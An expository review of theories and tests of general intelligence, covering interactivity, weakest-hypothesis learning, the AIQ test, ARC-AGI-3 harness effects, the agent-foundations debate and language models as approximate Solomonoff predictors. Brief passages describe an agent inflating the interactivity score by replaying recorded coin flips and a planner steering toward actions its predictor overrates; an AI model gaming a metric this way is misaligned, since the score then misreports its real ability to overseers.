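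Earlier experiments often limited the agent by hand, for example by restricting its memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and that they make it harder to benefit from giving an agent more capacity. They instead put the agent inside an infinite world that runs it as a program.

Their example of such a world is the Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. These simple rules are enough to build a universal Turing machine out of the cells. An agent is a program that runs on a finite patch of the grid and exchanges observations and actions with the cells around it. The rest of the grid is always larger than the patch, so there are always some behaviours the agent cannot produce. AIXI, by contrast, is as unlimited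 as its environment.

This solves only part of the problem of embedded agents. Lewandowski and colleagues assume that the surroundings affect the agent's patch only through its observations. In such a model, Omega could not rewrite Rob's program and could learn it only from Rob's actions.

### A measure of continual adaptation

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such agents, which they call interactivity. It measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour over the next *T* steps:

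$$I_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

Both terms measure the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future observations and actions, but in the second term the program can also read the past. Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment itself as the universal machine that defines *K*.

If an agent's next 1,000 bits of behaviour are all zeros, a short program can produce them with or without the agent's past, so interactivity is close to 0. If they are new coin flips, the program has to be about 1,000 bits long either way, and interactivity is again close to 0. If the behaviour takes a program of 800 bits to produce without the past but only 100 bits with it, interactivity is 700. Interactivity is high only when the agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its experience.

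Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and roughly its full capacity. A larger agent can therefore achieve more interactivity. They also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning.

However, an agent could record 1,000 coin flips and then replay them forever. After the first round, its next 1,000 bits would be complex on their own but easy to predict from the past, so it would score close to 1,000 without adapting to anything. The theorem about learning does not exclude this, because the proof counts any update to the agent's internal state as learning, even a counter that marks its place in the recording. Lewandowski and colleagues call it a speculative thesis that interactivity measures a capability for adaptation, and this example is a reason to doubt it.

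### Deep linear and nonlinear networks

Because *K* is incomputable, the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues make two copies of the predictor, freeze one, and let the other keep learning. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus that of the learning copy. If the totals are 12 and 5, interactivity is 7. An agent scores well if it does things that it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict. If its predictor stops learning, both copies make the same errors, so the score is zero.

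The experiment has no outside world. The agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step, it simulates its next ten actions, adjusts its policy to increase interactivity, and takes an action. The predictor then learns from what happened.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for the policy. In a deep linear network, each layer only computes weighted sums, so several layers can't represent anything a single layer couldn't. The nonlinear network also replaced negative values with zero between layers, a standard technique that lets a network represent much more complicated functions.

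The linear network maintained its interactivity, while the nonlinear network's collapsed. The linear network's actions formed waves that changed over time, so the frozen predictor could follow them briefly, but only a learning predictor could keep up. The nonlinear network's actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and adding layers helped a lot. Extra layers don't let a linear network represent anything new, so their benefit must come from how the network learns.

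This result is surprising because the network that could represent less did better. But the experiment may favour linear networks. The predictor was linear, so it could learn the linear network's waves more easily than complicated nonlinear patterns. The networks also had at most four layers, but the training method passed through them once for each of the ten simulated actions, so a four-layer network was trained as though it had 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain the difference.

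Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time becomes less able to learn, and they cite earlier work in which linear methods avoided this. This suggests that the difficulty of continual learning is not unique to their task. The interactivity results have not yet been tested in an external environment, where the agent would also have to learn a model of its surroundings or find another way to estimate its score. They also speculate that agents with high interactivity learn ordinary tasks better, which would be useful to test.

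### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

A learner has to choose among hypotheses that fit its data. Bennett (2025) argues in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that universal theories choose wrongly by favouring simple ones. He reasons that a hypothesis's simplicity depends on how it is written, and so on the machine that interprets it, whereas its success depends on what it does in the world. He calls judging software apart from its hardware and surroundings "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

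Leike and Hutter's theorems show that AIXI depends on the choice of machine. Bennett's alternative is to choose the hypothesis that rules out as little as possible while still doing what the task requires. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) defines the weakness of a statement as the size of its extension, which is roughly the set of all the more detailed descriptions that the statement allows.

A simplified example shows how this can differ from choosing the shortest hypothesis. A lottery has tickets numbered 1 to 12. Ticket 4 has won, and tickets 5 and 10 have lost. The learner can describe the winning tickets with the terms "even", "below 9" and "equal to 4", alone or in combination.

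| Hypothesis | Number of terms | Tickets it allows | Fits the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | No, because 10 lost |
| Below 9 | 1 | 1 to 8 | No, because 5 lost |
| Equal to 4 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Even and below 9 | 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Yes |

A learner that prefers the shortest hypothesis chooses "equal to 4" and predicts that ticket 6 will lose. One that prefers the weakest chooses "even and below 9" and predicts that ticket 6 can win. The results so far don't show which is right. Bennett proposes that the weaker hypothesis is more likely to hold for new cases because it adds fewer restrictions that the data did not require.

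He proves that no other rule for choosing hypotheses needs fewer examples to generalise, if all tasks expressible in the learner's vocabulary are equally likely. This assumption differs from the uniform average in Wolpert's theorems, under which all methods would tie, but real tasks may not fit either one. Goldblum and colleagues found that real data are far from random, so the proof may have little bearing on the tasks people care about.

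Weakness also depends on how the learner describes the world. Suppose one hypothesis allows tickets 1, 3 and 4, and another allows tickets 4, 6, 8 and 12. The second is weaker because it allows more tickets. But if the learner can also distinguish ten colours, only on tickets 1 and 3, the first hypothesis allows 21 kinds of ticket and becomes the weaker one. The choice of vocabulary therefore matters in a similar way to the choice of universal machine. Bennett answers that an agent's body and surroundings determine what it can distinguish, so the theorist doesn't choose the vocabulary arbitrarily. That helps with describing an existing agent, but the designer of a new one still has to choose its sensors.

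### Binary arithmetic

In a 2023 paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett used binary arithmetic to compare choosing the weakest hypothesis with choosing the one that has the shortest description. The learner sees some examples of a calculation and has to find a hypothesis that also covers the rest. The weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

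The experiment is useful because both rules receive the same examples and the result could have gone the other way. It also measures the difference, which the proof does not. But a range from 1.1 to 5 means weakness sometimes has only a small advantage. Description length also depends on the language Bennett chose for the hypotheses, so the shortest hypothesis in another language might do as well.

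Bennett accepts that simplicity and generalisation often go together, and attributes this to the limited vocabulary of any real system. If evolution or training favours systems that predict well, the simplest expressions in those systems' vocabularies will tend to stand for weak constraints. Simple hypotheses would then generalise because they are usually weak. This would explain why methods based on compression work, but it makes the two theories hard to tell apart on most real data, because both favour similar hypotheses.

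The main practical difficulty is finding the weakest hypothesis. Unlike *K*, weakness is computable when the vocabulary is finite, but the number of possible statements can double with each new term, reaching about a billion with 30 independent terms. To use the rule on images or language, a researcher would need an estimate of weakness that takes much less computation than a full count.

Bennett produced both the proof and the arithmetic experiment, so an independent replication would add more support than another proof by him. Binary arithmetic is also an unusually clean test, with no noise and an exact rule to find. A harder test could use real data, like the tables that Goldblum and colleagues collected, and check whether an estimate of weakness is better than their compression bound at predicting which networks do well on new data.

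## How can a theory of general intelligence be tested?

A theory of general intelligence can contain definitions, theorems and claims about what a system will do. A definition should be judged by its usefulness, because it is neither true nor false. A theorem with a correct proof is true, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Experiments can show that a claim about what a system will do is false.

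AIXI is mainly a definition of the best agent, and a proof can show that such a definition is useless. For example, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't pick out a best agent. A comparable result could undermine the Legg-Hutter score, which ranks AIXI first. If changing the universal machine from one ordinary programming language to another completely reordered the same agents, "more intelligent" would mean little until somebody chose a language.

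Bounded optimality is also a definition, but Russell and Subramanian used it to prove theorems about their mail sorter. The theorems assume that the designer knows how likely the next letter is to arrive by any given time. If the designer plans for steady arrivals but a real post office gets its letters in bursts, some other sequence of networks may do better. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to that post office.

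A small learning model can support an empirical claim, such as Bennett's claim that the weakest hypothesis generalises better than the shortest. If the shortest had generalised better in his experiment with binary arithmetic, the claim would have been wrong for that task. His proof would still hold, because it is about an average over every task the learner can express, and binary arithmetic is only one of them.

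### Turning the Legg-Hutter score into a test

In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) call the Legg-Hutter score a definition "but not a test", because measuring it would require giving an agent infinite time in each of infinitely many environments. Most intelligence tests have the opposite weakness, because their designers wrote the questions first and let them define the ability, much as people built thermometers before they knew exactly what temperature was.

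Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, derived a runnable test from the definition. They call it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. A computer picks bits at random until they form a complete program, runs the program as an environment, and lets the agent interact with it for a fixed number of cycles. After *N* programs, the estimate of the agent's score is

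$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is one of the sampled programs and the last term is the reward that agent π earned in it. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> is gone because the sampling already favours simple environments.

This also means the testers don't have to calculate *K*. An earlier test, the C-test, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single program with 15 symbols. The disadvantage of AIQ is that the testers never learn how complex an environment is, because they know only the length of one program that produces it.

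Legg and Veness's environments are programs in BF, a language with eight symbols. These are instructions to move along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random number. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation.

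For example, the program `,..` reads an action and writes it twice, once as the reward and once as the observation. If the actions are the numbers 0 to 4, 4 earns a reward of 100 and 0 earns −100. Legg and Veness run every program a second time with the rewards reversed, which makes 0 the best action. An agent that acts at random therefore averages zero over the two runs. An agent that has found the best action and takes it nine times in ten, choosing at random otherwise, averages 90 in each run.

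Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within that limit. Almost 40% of the sampled programs have ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest make dull environments. But once programs reached 30 symbols, Legg and Veness could not make sense of many of the environments.

They tested six agents. The table lists them from the lowest score to the highest in episodes of 100,000 cycles.

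| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, with a learning rate that adjusts itself |
| MC-AIXI | The context trees and sampled planning of MC-AIXI-CTW |

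Legg and Veness had expected this ranking. In shorter episodes, however, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complicated model takes longer to learn.

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiment with new programs and got the same order. His best scores for the four simple learners were within 1.4 points of the originals. For MC-AIXI, they ranged from 3.5 points higher in the shortest episodes to 4.3 points lower in the longest, but he did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used.

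An agent's AIQ depends a lot on its settings. Vadinský tested 840 versions of MC-AIXI in episodes of 100,000 cycles, and their average AIQ was 47.5. Those that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. More memory was less helpful. In the best group, agents with context trees of depth 8 averaged 51.9, and those with deeper trees averaged 50.0. A low AIQ may therefore reflect poor settings rather than a poor design, and finding good settings takes a lot of computation.

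### The choice of language

AIQ still depends on the choice of universal machine. Legg and Veness explain that a language like Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and some basic physics, so that the common environments resembled the real world, but it would be much harder to build.

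Legg and Veness accept that some universal machines give absurd results. They hoped that a simple and natural one would give sensible results, and find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first language they tried. They also changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and report much the same results each time.

Vadinský, however, found that the ranking changed when he changed the number of symbols, and with it the number of available actions. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to five symbols. If so, the agents were less general than their original scores implied, and a test with only five symbols could not have revealed this.

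Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, judges AIQ reliable overall but notes that the differences between agents are small, so the environments may be too simple. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, later compared Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks to choose actions directly. Given enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. This result is consistent with the test being too easy to separate the methods, but the three may also be about equally general.

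So far, AIQ has ranked a few simple agents sensibly using one simple language. The strongest evidence against the Legg-Hutter score would be if the rankings varied greatly between ordinary languages, and nobody has yet tested this by running the same agents in several of them.

### People who score no better than a simple program

Researchers in another project built a test for both people and machines. The test worlds had three, six or nine states, and the reward moved through them along a fixed path. People did no better than a Q-learner with a simple table. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". The possible reasons they mention include that the patterns were too simple and that the worlds had no noise or other agents.

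Researchers often test a definition by applying it to cases where they think they know the answer. The risk is that they can blame the test whenever a result surprises them. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score very high compared with some learning algorithms, so the experiment's result might have been correct by their definition. The conclusion would be more convincing if the researchers had decided beforehand which results would lead them to reject the test.

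A test can also give a high score to a system that lacks general intelligence. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small Perl program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. These tests are informative about people because those who do well on them tend to do well at other mental tasks, but nobody would expect the same of this program.

### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure, because a designer can make a system almost arbitrarily skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice. The Legg-Hutter score counts reward regardless of how the agent gained the ability to earn it, so an agent with the right answers built in would score well on it but badly by Chollet's definition.

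ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, uses a similar definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: AGI is the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

About 500 members of the public played the games before release. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If three people finish a level in 20, 30 and 60 actions and a fourth gives up, the baseline is 30, because the fourth person isn't counted. Leaving out players who give up makes the standard more demanding. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average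 human tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's theory of what would be hard for AI was specific enough for an experiment to refute. Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that AI would remain less efficient than people, needing many more actions even in games it eventually solved. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that its prediction failed, except for systems that search by brute force.

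The number of actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game, not what Astra learned in training. CompressARC, by contrast, starts each puzzle with an untrained network. Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier practice and built-in knowledge, so even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would measure only part of what he means by intelligence.

### One model with two scores

Astra's score depended heavily on the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model can retain. ARC Prize published results for two harnesses on the same day. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off.

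| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

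OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before its next move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

A fair comparison between the two models has to use the same harness. On the standard one, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement. Many news reports instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, including one by the technology site TNW, which later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

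ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Under Russell and Subramanian's framework, neither score belongs to the model alone, because they define a program's value only for a particular machine, and a harness that controls memory is in effect part of that machine. A claim that a system learns as efficiently as people must therefore specify the harness, just as the prediction about the coin counter specified three counters.

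ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even with a score of 99.9%. The games are small, nothing in them happens by chance, and each has a definite goal.

### When small results don't carry over

Practical theories usually get their evidence from small systems, which may succeed for reasons that disappear at a larger size. Even in AIQ tests, rankings depend on the settings. MC-AIXI came first only in longer episodes, and the change in ranking that Vadinský found would not have appeared with only five symbols. These changes in settings are tiny compared with the step from a BF program to the real world.

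Testing at a single size also can't show how performance will change with size. Suppose a learner needs 5,000 cycles to master a grid with 25 cells. One theory predicts that learning time grows in proportion to the number of cells, and another predicts that it grows with the square of that number. Both fit this result, but on a grid with 100 cells the first predicts 20,000 cycles and the second 80,000, so a second experiment can rule out at least one of them. The prediction is most useful if the researcher writes it down before running the larger experiment.

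Another danger is that the test and the method may come from the same theory. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on algorithmic complexity. In one experiment, three prediction models had to guess the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a hidden pattern, the best model was right 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached 50%. The researchers used their own method as the gold standard, which estimates complexity by running a very large number of small programs.

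But that method had also determined which sequences counted as patterned. Its success is therefore partly a result of the test's design, and is weak evidence of how it would do on data from another source. Only an experiment outside the simplified setting could support the claim by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues that working in that setting involves no loss of generality.

Small tests can also make a system look less capable than it is. Someone who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% might have concluded that the model could hardly learn new games, when much of the problem was that it kept losing its memory. To avoid either mistake, researchers can change one feature at a time to find out why a system succeeds or fails, as OpenAI did when it examined the harness. That explanation is more likely than the score to hold for a larger system.

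### Mathematics, science or neither?

Some researchers who study ideal agents do not plan experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) defends this approach for the field of that name, whose researchers try to work out mathematically what agents are, mainly for the sake of AI safety. He says the work is not quite mathematics, because he is trying to understand something real and mathematical theorems don't have to describe reality. He says it is not quite science either, because scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, while he thinks we already know the relevant laws, those of computation and learning algorithms, and need to work out what they will produce.

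He gives two further reasons for not running experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous. He also compares his field with the theory of computation, much of which came before computers. People designed programming languages that could express any computation before anyone had built a machine that could run them.

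An anonymous commenter objected that people and current AI models are already available to study as partial agents, and that experiments on the models are cheap. If a theory of agents applies to neither, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI. The commenter also thought that computation might be a misleading example, because it has an unusually neat mathematical theory. We remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful, but much more of it did not.

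Another commenter, aysja, replied that many basic scientific ideas, including Turing machines and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, came from thinking rather than experiments. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The first commenter answered that these ideas became part of science because people later checked them against observations. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that a theorist can start without experiments but will eventually need them.

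Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, whose critics complain that its distinctive predictions concern energies far beyond any experiment. He thinks agent foundations is also beyond the reach of experiment, because it reasons about idealised superintelligence. Alex_Altair replied that this misunderstands his aim, which is a theory of agency in general that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He does not have one yet after a little over three years of work, and would not be surprised to need a few more.

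The reply makes his position more scientific, but it is hard to reconcile with his original post, where he says he can't usefully experiment on current models because they don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. A theory that makes predictions about current systems must apply to them at least in part. He could reconcile the two by saying which properties of agents he expects even weak systems to have.

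Distinguishing definitions, theorems and empirical claims resolves part of the dispute. Nobody needs an experiment to check a proof, and a theorist may spend years looking for a good definition before there is anything to test. But researchers who are still looking can always ask for more time, so no particular failure counts against their programme. Showell complains that agent foundations has stayed at this stage for too long.

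Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs answered Showell with a prediction he had made, that language models would predict sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal prior reasonably well without extra training. He reports that they do. Failure would have counted against his view that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, but it would not have affected AIXI's definition or the theorems about it.

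## Do large language models support either side?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Wyeth expects it to approximate Solomonoff induction, even though nobody builds a universal prior into it. The argument is that predicting a text well is the same task as compressing it, and that a network that learns from many sources ends up behaving like a Bayesian mixture over them.

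### Prediction as compression

At each step, the network gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. Training penalises it by its log loss, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the symbol that did come next. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/8 costs 3 bits and 1/1,024 costs 10 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. The loss for a text of *n* symbols is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 \rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

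where ρ is the network's probability for symbol *x<sub>t</sub>*, given all the symbols before it.

Without any predictions, a text of four symbols from an alphabet of eight takes 12 bits to store, because each symbol needs 3 bits. If the network gives the four symbols that occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. A method called arithmetic coding can use these predictions to compress the text to about that length. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into eight segments, each as wide as the probability of its symbol, picks the segment for the first symbol, and divides that segment in the same way for the second. After four symbols, the remaining segment is 1/128 wide, and locating it takes about 7 bits plus a small overhead. The receiver runs the same network and makes the same divisions to recover the text.

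Lowering the log loss therefore shortens the compressed file. Hutter has long offered a prize for compressing a fixed portion of Wikipedia, based on the idea that good compression requires knowledge. But ordinary programs such as gzip also compress text, so the equivalence between prediction and compression alone does not connect language models with universal induction.

### From many sources to one mixture

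Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain the second step in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review mainly of their own work. Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the network isn't told which. Of the training sequences that begin with a head, 80% come from the first coin, so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them continue with another head. The network gets the lowest loss by predicting 0.68 after one head and, by the same reasoning, 0.76 after two. Someone who knew about both coins and started with equal priors would get the same numbers from Bayes' rule.

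The network's adjustable numbers stay fixed after training, but it can still infer from the tosses so far which coin is being tossed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training has already fitted the network to give the answer that the Bayesian calculation would produce, so it doesn't carry out that calculation explicitly.

A mixture also predicts nearly as well as the true source. If the true source has weight *w*, the mixture's total loss is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*) bits more than the loss from predicting with the true source's probabilities. This bound holds for sequences of any length and is one bit for the two coins.

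A real network matches the mixture only if the network is large enough to represent it and training finds the right settings. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested whether language models behave as Bayesians in this sense. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.7 might move to 0.73 after a head and 0.64 after a tail. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probability of each result, is still about 0.7, because a Bayesian who could foresee a shift in one direction would already have made it. Falck and colleagues found that leading models of the time systematically broke this rule.

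Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That defends the theorem, but researchers can infer little from the theorem about any particular language model until they measure how close the model comes to the ideal.

### Networks trained on random programs

The mixture depends on the training data. A network trained only on coin tosses learns to predict coin tosses well. To approximate Solomonoff induction, a network would have to learn from the outputs of random programs, with shorter programs appearing more often. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way.

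Their programs used a variant of BF, the language that Legg and Veness used for their intelligence test. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. Most random programs print dull output, so the researchers sampled from a distribution that produced interesting programs 137 times as often. They proved that this keeps the mixture universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program still has some chance of appearing. Using the new distribution is equivalent to choosing a different universal machine.

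The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers, the type behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. They also trained separate networks on two easier kinds of data, so they had three tests:

| Training data | What the researchers could compare with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
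| Sequences from random context trees | Context tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor here | The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Outputs of random programs | An upper limit on Solomonoff's loss | All the networks did better than the limit |

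The first result is the strongest evidence for the Bayesian account, because the researchers could calculate the ideal predictions and the transformer's nearly matched them. The third is harder to interpret. Solomonoff's loss on a sequence is at most the length of any program that prints it, so the researchers used the lengths of shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data as upper bounds. If such a program is 60 bits long and a network's loss is 50 bits, the network's loss is below the upper bound. But Solomonoff's loss, which nobody can compute, might be 20 bits.

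The researchers trained the networks on sequences of 256 symbols and then tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers failed on the longer sequences, while the LSTMs did much better. Context tree weighting works at any length. A network can therefore match the Bayesian ideal on data similar to its training data without having learned the same method.

The researchers also tested whether training on random programs helped with the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, but with only a small gain in accuracy, and LSTMs transferred best to the context trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction. They also point out that ordinary language models have an advantage because people wrote their training data, so the data resemble the tasks people care about, while random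 programs may not.

### Text models that compress pictures

A language model that had learned only facts about text should be bad at compressing anything else. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used models trained on text to compress text, images and sound, and the review by Genewein and colleagues includes their measurements. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the size of the model, for 1 GB of text.

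| Compressor | Text | Images | Sound | Text, including the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG, designed for images | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million adjustable numbers | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

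The largest model, Chinchilla, compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. The small transformer compressed text well but more than doubled the size of image and sound files. Training on text evidently helped the larger models find patterns in images and sound too, as one would expect of a step towards universal prediction.

The last column looks much worse for that interpretation, because Chinchilla takes up about 140 GB, far more than the 1 GB of text it is used to compress. The comparison changes with more data because the model is stored only once. Chinchilla saves about 0.4 GB more than gzip on each gigabyte of text, so its total size, including the model, would match gzip's after about 350 GB of text if both compression rates stayed the same. The true figure is probably higher, because the test split the data into 2,048-byte pieces, and ordinary compressors usually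 do better on longer pieces.

Prediction can also replace some planning. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million chess games in which Stockfish, a very strong chess program, had rated the positions and moves. The network reached a tournament rating of 2299 and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without explicitly searching ahead. Most of the positions in its test games, and all of the puzzles, were missing from its training data, so memorised answers can't explain the results. But it learned from ratings that Stockfish had produced by searching, and it was still weaker than Stockfish.

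### From a predictor to AIXI

AIXI Labs goes further in a comment under its announcement: "The best known AIXI approximation is LLMs". But Solomonoff induction is only the predicting half of AIXI, and a model trained only to predict text has no reward to maximise.

Researchers have proposed several ways to close this gap. In their report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues suggest adding explicit planning to a large predictor. AIXI Labs calls roughly this idea MC-AIXI-LLM, with a language model proposing actions and writing programs that represent possible rewards. Self-AIXI, an ideal agent by Elliot Catt and colleagues, predicts its own future actions along with the environment and looks only one step ahead. Its expected reward approaches that of AIXI. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts reward directly. These agents show that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, but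 the theorems are about ideal predictors.

A predictor that learns by watching others can go wrong as soon as it acts. In the tiger game, suppose a network trains on records of an expert who already knows where the gold is and opens that door. In these records, the door the expert opens always has gold behind it. When the network plays, it may open a door at random without listening first, because it treats its own choice as evidence that the gold is there. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion, and say that an agent needs to observe the consequences of its own actions to avoid it.

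They also describe a benchmark in which leading models of the time could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but played it badly, even when given long records of expert play. Their conclusion that such performance was still brittle in early 2026 may be out of date. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline. Developers also train current models by reward, so this progress doesn't show that predicting text is enough to produce a good agent.

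### When a good predictor is only nearly ideal

Even for prediction, being close to the ideal on average may not be enough. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what happens to Solomonoff's guarantee when a network's expected loss is slightly higher than the ideal predictor's. Let η be the difference in bits over a whole sequence. They prove that the total squared error in an environment μ is at most of the order of

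$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The first term is the ideal predictor's guarantee. The second can be very large even when η is tiny. Suppose η is 0.01 and a sequence begins with a pattern that occurs in only one of every 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, sequences drawn from the mixture. After that pattern, a network could guess at random for the next 10 million symbols and raise its expected loss by no more than 0.01 bits, because the pattern is so rare. But in an environment that always begins with the pattern and then continues predictably, the network would make 10 million useless predictions, while the ideal predictor would soon learn the sequence.

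Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible in infinitely many environments, so nobody can improve the guarantee without further assumptions. They do not show that trained networks make such errors. Averaged over all environments with the usual weights, the extra error is only of the order of η. A model can therefore score very well on a broad benchmark and still do badly in rare situations.

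An agent can make the problem worse by seeking out those situations. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to predictors that an agent uses for planning. If the training data contain an action only once in 1,000 opportunities, and the agent always takes it, an excess loss of 0.01 bits can become 10 bits. If the plan needs two such actions in a row, the excess loss can grow by a factor of a million. A planner also tends to choose actions for which the predictor is too optimistic, and those may be the ones with the least data. Suwandi adds that low loss on unrelated text does not show that a model meets the conditions of these theorems.

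It is reasonable to call language models the best approximation of Solomonoff induction so far, in the sense that no other system predicts so many kinds of data so well. But there is much less reason to assume that AIXI's guarantees carry over to agents built from them.

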